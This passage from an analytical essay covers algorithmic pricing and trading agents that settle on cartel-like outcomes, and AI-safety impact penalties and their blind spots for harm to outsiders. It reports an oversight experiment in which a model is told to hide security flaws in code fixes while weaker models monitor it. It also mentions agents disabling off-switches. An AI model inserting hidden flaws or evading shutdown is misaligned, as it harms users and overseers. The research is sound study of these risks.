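In both the low-noise and high-noise markets, a higher profit index went with lower informativeness, more mispricing and lower liquidity. In the $2 asset example, moving from full competition to a full cartel increases mispricing from 33 to 50 cents and reduces informativeness by 44%.

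### The warning about simpler algorithms

A regulator might try to prevent collusion by limiting what trading programs can remember or how complex they can be. Dou and colleagues warn that this could backfire. Such limits may stop programs from punishing each other, but they may also make over-pruning worse.

Their results support part of this warning. Cruder learning raised the profit index in the high-noise market, but in the low-noise market, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the index from about 0.7 to 0.3. The same change can therefore help outsiders in one market and harm them in another.

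The evidence about memory is weaker. When the low-noise traders lost their memory of the previous price, their excess profits disappeared and over-pruning didn't take over. High-noise traders already make little use of that price, so removing it would probably change little. The warning seems well founded for rules that make programs learn less accurately in noisy markets. A safety rule that made a program abandon any order after a few large losses could have this effect.

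### From accidental caution to designed caution

Nobody in these simulations chose caution as a safety measure, and the forms of conservative training differ in how closely they resemble over-pruning. Risk aversion is the closest, because of the special case in the proof. A penalty for large losses might also discourage large orders, since those orders produce the worst results when noise goes against them. Pessimism is less similar, because a pessimistic agent marks down actions it has little data about, whereas an over-pruning trader may have tried a large order hundreds of times and still have the wrong estimate.

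The traders are also much simpler than many modern AI systems. Each keeps a table of 46,500 estimates and can't apply what it learns in one situation to another. Dou and colleagues argue that over-pruning is a general feature of reinforcement learning, because any learner that favours what has worked before will neglect what has gone badly. They also say future work should use more advanced methods and realistic market data. Critics can reply that better learning rules would remove the bias, in which case the learning rule is at fault, not caution.

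*AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* offers some support from a different kind of market. In it, Colliard describes work with Foucault and Lovo on algorithms that set prices for investors. These algorithms also stop exploring too soon and settle on uncompetitive prices, so investors pay more. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on one particular model, but the caution is again accidental.

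In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without any agreement. His objection is fair for the over-pruning traders, which neither communicate nor punish each other, and it matters for the law.

### Traders that plan ahead

More recent work by the same team has moved away from caution. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes a follow-up study of programs that can anticipate how a market will develop and plan for it. The simulated market includes traders who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. When good news arrives, the programs push the price above the asset's true value, then sell to these traders as the price comes back down. The programs learn to coordinate this without communicating,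 and Goldstein says that something like the threat of punishment keeps them coordinating.

These programs harm outsiders by trading too aggressively, whereas the over-pruning traders harmed them by holding back. Replacing crude learners with more capable ones may therefore remove accidental caution without making outsiders safe. Supporters of caution could also use this result to argue that a program that avoided large, risky positions might be less willing to inflate a price. Goldstein doesn't report a test of this.

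Goldstein argues that such experiments should predict real behaviour well because algorithms, unlike people, aren't aware of being in a laboratory. This removes one common objection to laboratory studies, but it doesn't show that real markets resemble the simulated ones or that trading firms use programs like these. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms. The team is now studying markets where people and AI programs trade against each other. People may have information that the programs lack, which could give them a reason to place the large orders that cautious programs have stopped placing.

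## The case that flawed learning or punishment is to blame, not caution

The traders in Dou and colleagues' noisy market were cautious only because they had learned the wrong lesson from bad luck. Some researchers therefore blame flawed learning for cartel-like outcomes. Others blame punishment, since the threat of retaliation from rivals can give an agent a real reason to hold back. If either explanation is right, we can learn little from existing simulations about whether a designer's caution would harm outsiders.

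### Punishment between pricing programs

The best-known evidence for punishment comes from Calvano and colleagues' experiments with Q-learning sellers. Price cuts set off temporary price wars, after which prices gradually recovered. Prices stayed high even when the researchers gave the sellers unequal costs or demand, changed the number of sellers, or added uncertainty.

Even a seller that cares only about today's profit will lower its price somewhat when a rival does, because the rival's cheaper product is taking its customers, so following a price cut isn't necessarily punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a seller in this market would respond to a $1 cut by lowering its own price by about 29 to 44 cents. They trained Q-learning sellers in the same way as the original study and forced one to cut its price for a round. The other responded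 with a cut about 1.3 times as large, and the seller forced to cut its price lost money. Sellers that ignored the future showed no clear reaction.

Tran and Yu also forced a seller to raise its price for one round. A seller protecting a cartel has no reason to punish this, since it gains customers when its rival charges more. But the other seller again cut its price, by about 1.26 times the rise. The sellers seem to react to any departure from their usual prices, not only to undercutting. This reaction still makes a one-round price cut unprofitable, but it is crude enforcement, which fits Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's finding that a better-planned deviation would have been profitable.

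### Sellers that never learn undercutting pays

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) reports that Abada and Lambin (2023) attributed apparent collusion between Q-learning programs to imperfect exploration. Abada and colleagues later found no collusion when the programs explored enough, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026).

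Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices without any punishment. In one of their cases, every estimate starts at zero. Suppose the two shops in the pricing table both happen to charge $10 in every trial round. Their estimates for $10 rise above zero while their estimates for $7.50 stay at zero, so both shops keep charging $10 when exploration ends.

If the shops explored completely at random, the chance that both would pick $10 for 20 rounds in a row would be about one in a trillion. The programs in the proof favour prices that have done well so far, which makes long runs of one price more likely, but the proof shows only that such lock-in is possible, not that it is common. The proof also works for the low price, so poor exploration can leave prices competitive too.

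One way to test this explanation is to tell each seller what the prices it didn't charge would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) studied a version of Q-learning that uses this information in counterfactual updates, so the seller updates its estimate for every price, not only the one it charged. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, summarise that study as finding that high prices depended heavily on the kind of update, and that counterfactual updates could make pricing more competitive.

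In the earlier example of two shops stuck at the high price, shop A would learn from a counterfactual update that the low price would have earned 6 that day. It would then cut its price the next day, without first having to try the low price at random. However, the update requires knowing how many customers the low price would have won, and real sellers often have to guess.

### High prices without caution

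Some optimistic programs also settle on high prices. An upper confidence bound (UCB) program chooses the action whose value could plausibly be highest, so it keeps returning to actions it has rarely tried. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied such programs in games with the same structure as the pricing table. Neither program could see what the other charged, so neither could learn to punish the other. Even so, two copies of a program with no randomness always settled on the high price.

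Identical programs of this kind make the same choice every day. In the pricing table, each earns 5 whenever it charges the high price and 4.5 whenever it charges the low one. It never earns the 6 it could get by undercutting, because its rival always cuts its price on the same day. Programs that keep making some random choices sometimes charge different prices, and Douglas and colleagues show that a broad class of them never settles on the high price in the long run.

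Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with several models of demand. UCB sellers kept prices high when they all used the same version, but much less so with more than three sellers. When sellers used different programs, prices quickly fell to the competitive level. Deng and colleagues found that newer methods based on neural networks generally set prices closer to the competitive level than Q-learning with a table did.

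The UCB sellers readily tried unfamiliar prices, yet their customers still paid too much. This kind of harm can therefore occur without caution, though caution could still be enough to cause it.

### Learners that cannot sustain a cartel

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a broad class of learners, called domination-avoiding, that end up near competitive prices. An action is δ-dominated if the same alternative would have earned more in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. A domination-avoiding learner almost never chooses such actions in the long run. More exactly, for any small fraction ε there is some δ above zero such that the learner eventually chooses δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds, whatever its rivals do.

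The proof works by elimination. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a unit costs $1, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the cartel price is about $1.93. Suppose neither seller can charge more than $1.93. A price of $1.66 then earns more than any higher price, whatever the rival charges, so both sellers eventually stop charging more than $1.66.

Once neither seller charges more than $1.66, a price of about $1.55 earns more than any higher price, so the sellers stop charging those higher prices too. The highest remaining price then falls to $1.51, then $1.49, and continues towards $1.47. A similar process removes prices that are too low. Nisan and Zerah prove that if the sellers choose from a list of prices, they eventually spend almost all their time within two steps of the competitive price.

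Many standard learning methods are domination-avoiding, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well. But a common test of good learning, no external regret, doesn't rule out high prices. It requires only that a learner eventually does as well on average as it would have done with the best single price. Nisan and Zerah construct a market where two learners pass this test at arbitrarily high prices. The learners usually charge the same high price, but occasionally both charge a far higher one. Buyers in this market have to buy whatever the price, so those rare rounds raise average profits above what any fixed price would have earned.

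### Why Q-learners escape the theorem

The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues also value future profits, so they are not domination-avoiding. If shop B answers any price cut by permanently charging the low price, as in the earlier example, a Q-learner setting shop A's price can learn to keep it high. A domination-avoiding learner must eventually give up the high price, because on each day, given what B charged, the low price would have earned more.

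Remembering past prices isn't enough for a learner to escape the theorem. Nisan and Zerah show that a domination-avoiding learner remains domination-avoiding if it runs a separate copy of its method for each possible pair of previous prices. To escape the theorem through memory, a learner must also consider how today's price affects tomorrow's profit.

The theorem gives less protection in noisy markets. In the high-noise trading market of Dou and colleagues, with an asset worth $2, the large order earns more on average, but random price movements would make the small order better in roughly 20% to 34% of rounds, depending on the rival's order. A domination-avoiding trader could therefore keep placing the small order, because it only has to drop an order that is worse almost every time.

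The theorem also does not show that pessimism is harmless. Whether a seller is domination-avoiding depends on what other prices would have earned, including prices the seller never tried. A pessimistic seller that refused to test a profitable price cut, and had no other way to learn about it, would not be domination-avoiding.

### Testing reactions in a copied market

Tran and Yu designed an audit to find out whether anyone is enforcing a cartel-like outcome. They copy a running market, including the agents' memories and all the random events still to come. In the copy, they force one agent to make a different move for a single round, then let both markets continue. For example, suppose both sellers are charging $1.81 and the researchers force one to charge $1.63. If the rival also charges $1.63 in the next round, but stays at $1.81 in the original market, the rival has matched the cut in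 full.

They add three checks:

- They test agents that can't collude, such as a trader with no rival or a seller that ignores future profits. If these agents hold back too, the restraint doesn't require a threat.
- They change the scale of the market, for instance by multiplying all prices and costs by ten. Any equilibrium keeps the same position between the competitive and cartel benchmarks, so a change in position suggests that the agents are following a fixed rule about numbers.
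- They tell some agents to punish, to see whether the audit can detect it.

The audit detected most of these punishers. It failed mainly when traders could see only the total of all orders. In that case, noise kept triggering the agents that were supposed to punish, and their reaction to a real deviation was too small to detect.

The audit then found no punishment among Q-learning traders in a market similar to that of Dou and colleagues. The traders' order sizes were 0.86 of the way from the competitive benchmark to the cartel benchmark, although their profit index was only 0.46. When the researchers forced one trader to place the order that was best for that round, its rival did not react, and the trader that deviated gained 23% of a round's competitive profit.

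Traders that ignored the future held back even more, with an order-size index of 1.24, beyond the cartel benchmark. A trader that ignored the future and had no rival also ordered about a third too little at the same learning rate. Neither kind of trader had an incentive to avoid punishment. When Tran and Yu gave the traders counterfactual updates, the index fell from 0.86 to −0.10, slightly more competitive than the equilibrium. This is strong evidence that over-pruning caused the traders to hold back.

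With very little noise, rivals did react, but too weakly to deter deviation, because the forced deviation still gained about 1% of a round's competitive profit. This is weaker evidence of punishment than Dou and colleagues found in their own low-noise market.

### What language models learned from their rivals

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices, mostly one with 0.6 billion parameters. Their method compares several sessions of the same market and makes the model more likely to repeat choices that earned more than the average across those sessions. It therefore can't teach the model about prices the model never tries.

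The model trained against three kinds of rival. One was a copy of itself. Another, called tit-for-tat, charged whatever the model had charged in the previous round. The third, a cheater, charged the cartel price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of all rounds. The model could stop the cheating for ten rounds by starting a price war, that is, by charging well below the competitive price.

The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%. The table gives the results from the first training run with each rival. The last column gives the gain from the cut over nine rounds, as a multiple of one round's competitive profit.

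| Rival in training | What the model learned | Usual price | Share of the cut its copy matched | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | Add a fixed 50 cents to cost | $1.50 | 0% | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | Keep the price high | $2.00 | 0% | +0.39 |
| Cheater | Match the rival's last price | $2.00 | 100% | −0.18 |

The model trained against tit-for-tat and the one trained against the cheater charged the same price and earned about 50% more than competitive profits. Only the cheater-trained model enforced that price, and not very well. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and the model learned to enforce high prices in only four of nine training runs. In two other runs, its copies undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below.

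The model trained against tit-for-tat had good reason not to cut its price in training, because its rival would have matched the cut. It then avoided cutting its price even against a copy that would not have responded. Punishment in training can therefore leave an agent with a habit that looks like caution and lowers its profit.

Foresight mattered here too. Models trained with no weight on future profits settled near the competitive price against tit-for-tat or the cheater, as one would expect from Nisan and Zerah's account.

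None of the models learned on its own to start a price war, although this would have earned about 5% more than matching the cheater's cuts. In each training run against the cheater, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. When the researchers forced the model to start a war in one of every ten responses to cheating, it learned to start wars in all four runs. The cheater then cut its price about 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8.

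In this case, poor exploration helped buyers. Because the models didn't discover price wars, their rival kept offering lower prices. Q-learners that tried every price discovered them in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience. So more exploration can teach agents to punish as well as to compete.

Language models that weren't told to punish almost never did so in the trading market. Two of 140 tests showed a significant reaction, about as many as chance would produce. Some models still appeared to collude because they didn't adjust their orders to the size of the market. For example, two copies of Qwen3-8B placed nearly the same orders in a market with little noise trading as in one with much more, so their order-size index was −5.1 in the first and 1.37 in the second.

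Among the prompted pricing models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, punished price cuts. Other models wrote about price wars but didn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full, but reached stable cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. When its instructions gave no weight to future profit, it followed cuts only about as far as a seller maximising today's profit would.

### Is caution a cause or a symptom?

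Better learning made the Q-learning traders compete, so their caution resulted from their mistakes. But outsiders lost because the traders placed small orders, and would have lost just as much if the traders had placed the same orders for another reason.

A designer could supply that reason by adding the risk penalty from Dou and colleagues' special case. If the asset is worth $2, a penalty strong enough to produce cartel orders would be $15.63 for an order of 125 units and $27.78 for an order of 167. The table shows trader A's results when trader B orders 125 units and doesn't react.

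| A's order | Average profit | Risk penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 units | $62.50 | $15.63 | $46.88 |
| 167 units | $69.44 | $27.78 | $41.67 |

Counterfactual updates would only confirm that the smaller order earns A more reward.

Tran and Yu did not test agents designed to avoid risk. Researchers could do so by training traders with and without a risk penalty and giving some traders in each group counterfactual updates. Traders with both the penalty and the updates would be the most informative. If they still held back while traders with only the updates competed, designed caution would itself be a cause.

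A forced deviation would help to confirm the diagnosis, as long as the researchers recorded the agent's reward as well as its profit over the following rounds:

| Reason for holding back | Does the rival retaliate? | Effect on profit | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning error | No | Rises | Rises |
| Punishment | Yes | Falls | Falls |
| Designed risk aversion | No | Rises | Falls |

Pessimism requires a different test because a pessimistic seller's reward may consist only of its profit. In that case, a successful price cut would raise both, just as it would if the seller had made a learning error. Researchers would need to replace the seller's low-end estimates with averages, change nothing else, and see whether it then cut its price.

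### What each diagnosis means for remedies

If learning errors keep prices high, sellers could learn more slowly, explore for longer or use counterfactual updates. But they may not want to. Douglas and colleagues point out that the programs that never settle on high prices are suboptimal for the firms that use them, because they never stop making random choices. Using different programs may be easier, since this was enough to lower prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments.

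If punishment keeps prices high, a regulator could stop programs from responding to rivals' prices, as Brown and MacKay (2023) recommended. This wouldn't work on the identical UCB programs, which kept prices high without seeing their rivals' prices. Programs made to ignore future profits wouldn't be deterred by punishment, but they would also ignore legitimate long-term benefits, such as keeping loyal customers.

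Neither kind of remedy would remove risk aversion that a designer built into the agent. The designer would have to weaken that aversion or make the agent's reward account for outsiders' losses.

Pessimism conflicts more directly with increased exploration, which it is meant to prevent. Counterfactual updates could ease this conflict where a designer can reliably calculate what a price cut would have earned, because the seller could then learn that the cut is worthwhile before making it. Without a reliable calculation, a pessimistic seller would still have reason to keep its price high.

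## The case that impact penalties count the wrong losses

The risk penalty in the trading example makes a trader cautious about its own profits, whereas an impact penalty makes an agent cautious about changing the rest of the world. Critics of impact penalties can accept caution and still object that the penalties may miss harm that many agents cause together, in addition to the problem of baselines that already include high prices.

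### Reward minus impact

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that has to move a box across a room. If it earns reward only for moving the box, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. A designer could penalise breaking vases, but the robot could do too many other kinds of damage to list. An impact penalty tries to cover all of them at once. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that fits most proposals:

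new reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

The designer has to choose how to measure deviation, how large to make λ, and what to use as the baseline. A poor measure can make things worse. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for every kilogram of waste. The AI would choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen.

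The strength of the penalty, λ, is hard to set safely. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider starting with a λ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that the next small reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing serious damage.

The choice of baseline matters most for outsiders. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. But an agent that is penalized for every departure from that state has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, as Amodei and colleagues point out. An inaction baseline uses what would have happened if the agent had never acted. That baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work. For example, a robot might earn its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt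 to match the baseline.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this with a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash.

All these baselines assume the world is in reasonable shape without the agent. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the status quo may reflect human preferences. But they also say side effects are only a proxy for harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

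### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward it could earn in the long run if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The method, attainable utility preservation, changes the reward as follows:

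new reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the task reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose a robot has two extra goals, on which it could earn 4 and 6 if it did nothing now. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck, reduces the first to 1 and leaves the second at 6. The total change is 3 out of 10, so with λ at 0.67, the value the researchers mostly used, the robot loses 0.2 in reward for pushing the crate.

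They tested the method in small grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal without, for example, trapping a crate or bumping into a person. Five random extra goals were enough to make the agent cautious, although none described the side effects to avoid. But the penalty could also stop the agent from reaching its goal. Reaching it ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue anything else, so agents with a λ above 1 never reached it.

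The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses because Turner and colleagues were concerned that an agent might disable its off-switch. Such an agent can do more than if its operators had shut it down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls such measures indexical because they track what the agent itself can do. Other people's losses count only if they affect the agent's options. For example, a shop's pricing program could pursue its extra goals equally well whether customers paid $7.50 or $10.

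### From grid worlds to language models

Later work has made these penalties easier to use with language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the agent's extra goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for a safe baseline action. The method also adjusts λ as it goes:

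new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The agent therefore becomes more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a safe one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss.

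In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 software bugs. For each bug, there was a 50% chance that the model was told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The least thorough fix was always safe and served as the baseline. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the fixes.

| | Hidden flaws | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline fix | 0% | 12.0% |
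| Method with a 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed very close to its target, though it lost most of the benefit of the thorough fixes. This is good evidence that a designer can control how often an agent causes a harm that someone can recognise and report. It doesn't show that the penalty covers harms missing from the loss measure, or harms already present in the baseline.

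### Harm that no single agent causes

In a hypothetical fishery, 100 agents each take one unit from a stock of fish that collapses if they take more than 50 in total. A coastal town depends on the stock, but the agents earn reward only for today's catch. The stock collapses, and it would still have collapsed if any one agent had stayed in port, because the others would have taken 99 units. Each agent's impact, measured against its own inaction, is therefore zero, although together they destroyed the stock.

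This is overdetermined harm, in which more agents contribute than the harm requires. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because λ times zero is still zero. Suppose each unit of fish is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, and the penalty for causing the collapse is 10. There are two kinds of equilibrium:

- Exactly 50 agents fish. Another agent that joined them would cause the collapse and lose 10, so it stays in port.
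- All 100 agents fish. An agent that stopped would give up its catch without saving the stock or avoiding any penalty, so nobody stops.

At least 50 agents would have to stop together to get from the harmful equilibrium to the harmless one. Each agent obeys its impact penalty perfectly in both. (Where harm builds up gradually, small permitted impacts can also add up as the number of agents grows.)

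Measuring impact from the starting state doesn't solve the problem either. The fish stock was healthy at the start, so every agent is penalized for the collapse, but each gets the same penalty whether or not it fishes. An agent still has no reason to stop fishing, and it may have a reason to sabotage the other boats.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that several low-impact AIs might have a large impact together, and they suggest using this deliberately. In their example, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that can deflect an asteroid, and each acts as if the other were switched off. Neither expects its own coordinate to change anything, since the laser would miss without the other coordinate, but with both, the laser deflects the asteroid and saves the Earth.

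To prevent unwanted combinations, they suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and output. They call this a patch, not a general solution, and it doesn't seem to work for the fishery. An agent that acts as if it were alone expects the total catch to be one unit, far below the limit, so it goes fishing.

### When a price cut counts as harm

Some penalties measure effects on other agents directly. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose several, one of which penalises an agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gives it no credit for leaving them better off. Simplified to one round, it is:

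new reward = own reward + c × Σ min(other's return after the action, other's return at the start)

The number c sets how much weight others get. Alamdari and colleagues did not apply the formula to a market, so what follows is an inference from it.

Suppose both shops in the pricing table start at the high price and c is 1. If shop A keeps its price, it scores its own profit of 5 plus B's 5, or 10. If it undercuts B, it scores 6 plus 3, or 9. The penalty for harming others therefore makes A keep its price high, as it would for any c above 0.5.

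Including the buyers in the formula would not change A's scores, because the formula doesn't count gains above the starting level. When A undercuts B, the profits in the table correspond to 800 sales at $7.50 and 300 at $10. That is 100 more sales than before, so 700 of the original customers now pay $2.50 less, and buyers gain at least $1,750. Even with this gain, A scores 10 for keeping its price and 9 for cutting it.

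Changing the baseline to the competitive outcome, where both shops charge the low price, isn't enough by itself. The table shows A's score in each case, in thousands of dollars, when B charges the high price. The buyers' return is zero when both shops charge the high price, and the figures use the buyers' smallest possible gain.

| Others included | Baseline | A keeps its price | A cuts its price |
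|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Existing high prices | 10 | 9 |
| Rival and buyers | Existing high prices | 10 | 9 |
| Rival | Competitive prices | 9.5 | 9 |
| Rival and buyers | Competitive prices | 9.5 | 10.75 |

A cuts its price only if the formula includes the buyers and uses a baseline that shows what they are losing. Once A has cut its price, B does better by cutting its price too.

The problem takes a different form with other penalties. Attainable utility preservation doesn't count the rival's loss. But if "doing nothing" means leaving the price alone, the program incurs no penalty for keeping a high price, and it does incur one for changing the price if the change affects its own options. The penalty would therefore favor keeping low prices as well as high ones. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal compares billions of features of the world with and without the AI, and one of their examples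 is the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If local prices were among the features, a noticeable price cut would count as an impact.

Overman and Bayati's penalty could discourage a price cut even when the overseer represents buyers. The penalty counts any difference from the baseline, so if this overseer scores the high price 3 and the cut 8, cutting the price adds 5 to the penalty. The penalty might fade if no harm occurs, since λ then falls. But if the loss measure counts every day of overcharging as harm, the baseline itself causes losses, contrary to the assumption in the proof. λ then rises every day the price stays high, which pushes the shop harder to keep overcharging its customers.

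*RLVP* (2026) shows a similar bias when it recommends penalising agents for what they do, never for what they fail to do. It is reasonable to worry about too many penalties, since agents trained on penalties alone never completed their task in its experiments. But the recommendation would not penalise a shop for leaving its price at $10, because the shop has only failed to cut it.

### Giving weight to other people's interests

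Supporters can reply that designers should include the people these penalties leave out and credit the agent for helping them. The main version of Alamdari and colleagues' method does this by adding other people's expected future returns to the agent's reward, whether the agent raises or lowers them. In the pricing example, with buyers included and a weight of 1 on everyone, cutting the price would score 10.75 and keeping it would score 10.

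In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. The second agent followed fixed rules, while the first learned how to act. The table shows both agents' rewards for different weights on the second agent.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
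| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent left with the key when the weight on the other agent was almost zero, but returned it when the weight was slightly higher. Returning the key left the first agent 1 worse off and the other 90 better off. So a very small weight can prevent a large harm, provided the designer knows whom to include and what they need.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, in which a designer can give each person a separate weight and an agent can reach an exit quickly by walking through Alice's flowers. With no weight on Alice, the agent tramples the flowers. With a weight of 1, it walks around them. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way too. The designer therefore decides whether Alice's losses count, and how much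 Bob can be delayed to protect her flowers.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to obtain realistic estimates of other people's values, or how to compare values on different scales. Their method also assumes that everyone else's behaviour is fixed, which brings back the fishery problem. Even if the designer gives the town a huge weight, an agent that takes the other 99 boats' behaviour as given will find that staying in port doesn't help the town.

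### Dividing the blame

Another reply is to measure the harm that a group does together and then divide the penalty among its members. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents such a method for robots that are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, several warehouse robots might carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at once and block it for human workers.

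A central monitor calculates the penalty P for what the robots are doing together. For each robot, it then finds m, the lowest penalty the group would have received if that robot alone had acted differently. The robot's blame score is:

blame score = ½ × (largest possible penalty + P − m)

(The full formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Each robot receives a share of P in proportion to its score. Suppose P is 10, which is also the largest possible penalty. One robot could have prevented all the harm, and a second could have prevented none. Their scores are 10 and 5, so the first is penalized 6.67 and the second 3.33.

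Protecting the fishery requires penalizing robots that couldn't have prevented the harm, though this may seem unfair. No single boat could have saved the stock, so all 100 have the same score. If the penalty for the collapse is 100, each boat gets a penalty of 1 instead of 0.

This may still not stop them from fishing, because the method puts each agent's own task first and reduces side effects only as far as the task allows. The penalty may change nothing if the task is to catch fish from this stock, but it would work better if the agents could fish elsewhere just as easily. When comparing methods, Rustagi and Saisubramanian changed the behaviour of only half the robots in each simulation. Doing the same here would leave 50 boats, just within the limit.

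Another test used two small delivery robots whose routes made some harm unavoidable. The robots spent about 40% of their time in harmful states without correction and 10% with the new method. Difference rewards, which penalize each robot only for the harm it could have prevented alone, barely reduced that time, to 39%. A version of the considerate reward did worse than no correction, at 47%. The new method's result is encouraging, but it comes from two robots on one map, and the researchers had adapted both competing methods.

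An earlier method by Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) had agents coordinate to avoid joint side effects, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian say it is too slow for large groups. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) instead scales penalties by a responsibility score. It derives the smallest penalty that keeps harm below a chosen limit, and halving the limit doubles the penalty.

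The blame method depends heavily on its monitor, which needs a definition of harm in advance, from its designers or from human feedback. It counts harm to the warehouse workers because the researchers thought to include it. For competing shops, someone would also have to build a monitor that tracks every shop's prices and estimates what buyers lose. If the monitor measured only the shops' losses, the method would blame whichever shop started a price war.

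### Taxing harm to others

Economists' standard remedy for harm to outsiders is a Pigovian tax, which charges whoever causes the harm an amount equal to its cost. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trains a central planner to set such taxes for a group of learning agents and to pay allowances to agents that help others. The planner learns which taxes and allowances produce the highest total reward, and this reportedly raised the total in two standard test games.

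Their definition of external harm could solve the fishery problem. It compares an agent's action with the best action available to it, assuming that all the other agents are also doing what is best for the group. If the town's losses count, the best plan is for 50 boats to fish and 50 to stay in port. If the others follow this plan, any boat from the second group that goes fishing raises the catch to 51 and causes the collapse, so the definition attributes the full loss to that boat, even when the other boats are actually fishing too.

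But Hua and colleagues define the good of the group as the sum of the agents' own rewards. The town is not an agent, so its losses don't count. The fishing agents care only about today's catch, so their best plan is for everyone to fish, and nobody owes any tax.

In the pricing table, the planner would make buyers worse off. The shops' combined earnings are highest, at 10, when both charge the high price, so the planner would learn to discourage price cuts. For example, it could tax A 2, the amount B loses when A undercuts it. A would then keep 4 if it cut its price, less than the 5 it earns by leaving it high. If the planner also counted the buyers' gain of at least 1.75, the tax would be at most 0.25, so A would keep at least 5.75 and would earn more by cutting its price.

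### Measuring what outsiders lose

Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious rule that leaves no one out by treating an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human. They argue that people may agree more easily about which acts have large effects than about which effects are good. But the rule could entrench high prices, because a price cut has a large effect on the owner of a rival shop, while keeping the price high has no effect on anyone if existing prices are the baseline.

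A measure of outsiders' losses therefore has to show whether outsiders gained or lost, as well as how much, and its baseline can't already include those losses. Buyers are a relatively easy case, because their losses are in money. In the pricing table, the minimum loss of $2,500 a day can be calculated from two prices and the number of sales. But nobody can observe the competitive price of $7.50 while both shops are charging $10. Estimating it requires knowing the shops' costs and how their customers respond to different prices. The shops hold much of that information, and they have little reason to share it with anyone who would use it to tax them.

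## Does risk aversion raise or lower prices?

Building risk aversion into a seller's program could leave buyers better or worse off. The special case from Dou and colleagues' trading market suggests that risk-averse traders would place smaller orders, at other people's expense. But a risk-averse shop may lower its prices, because a low price can be the safer choice. The effect depends on which choice makes the seller's profit more variable.

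### Sellers who choose how much to produce

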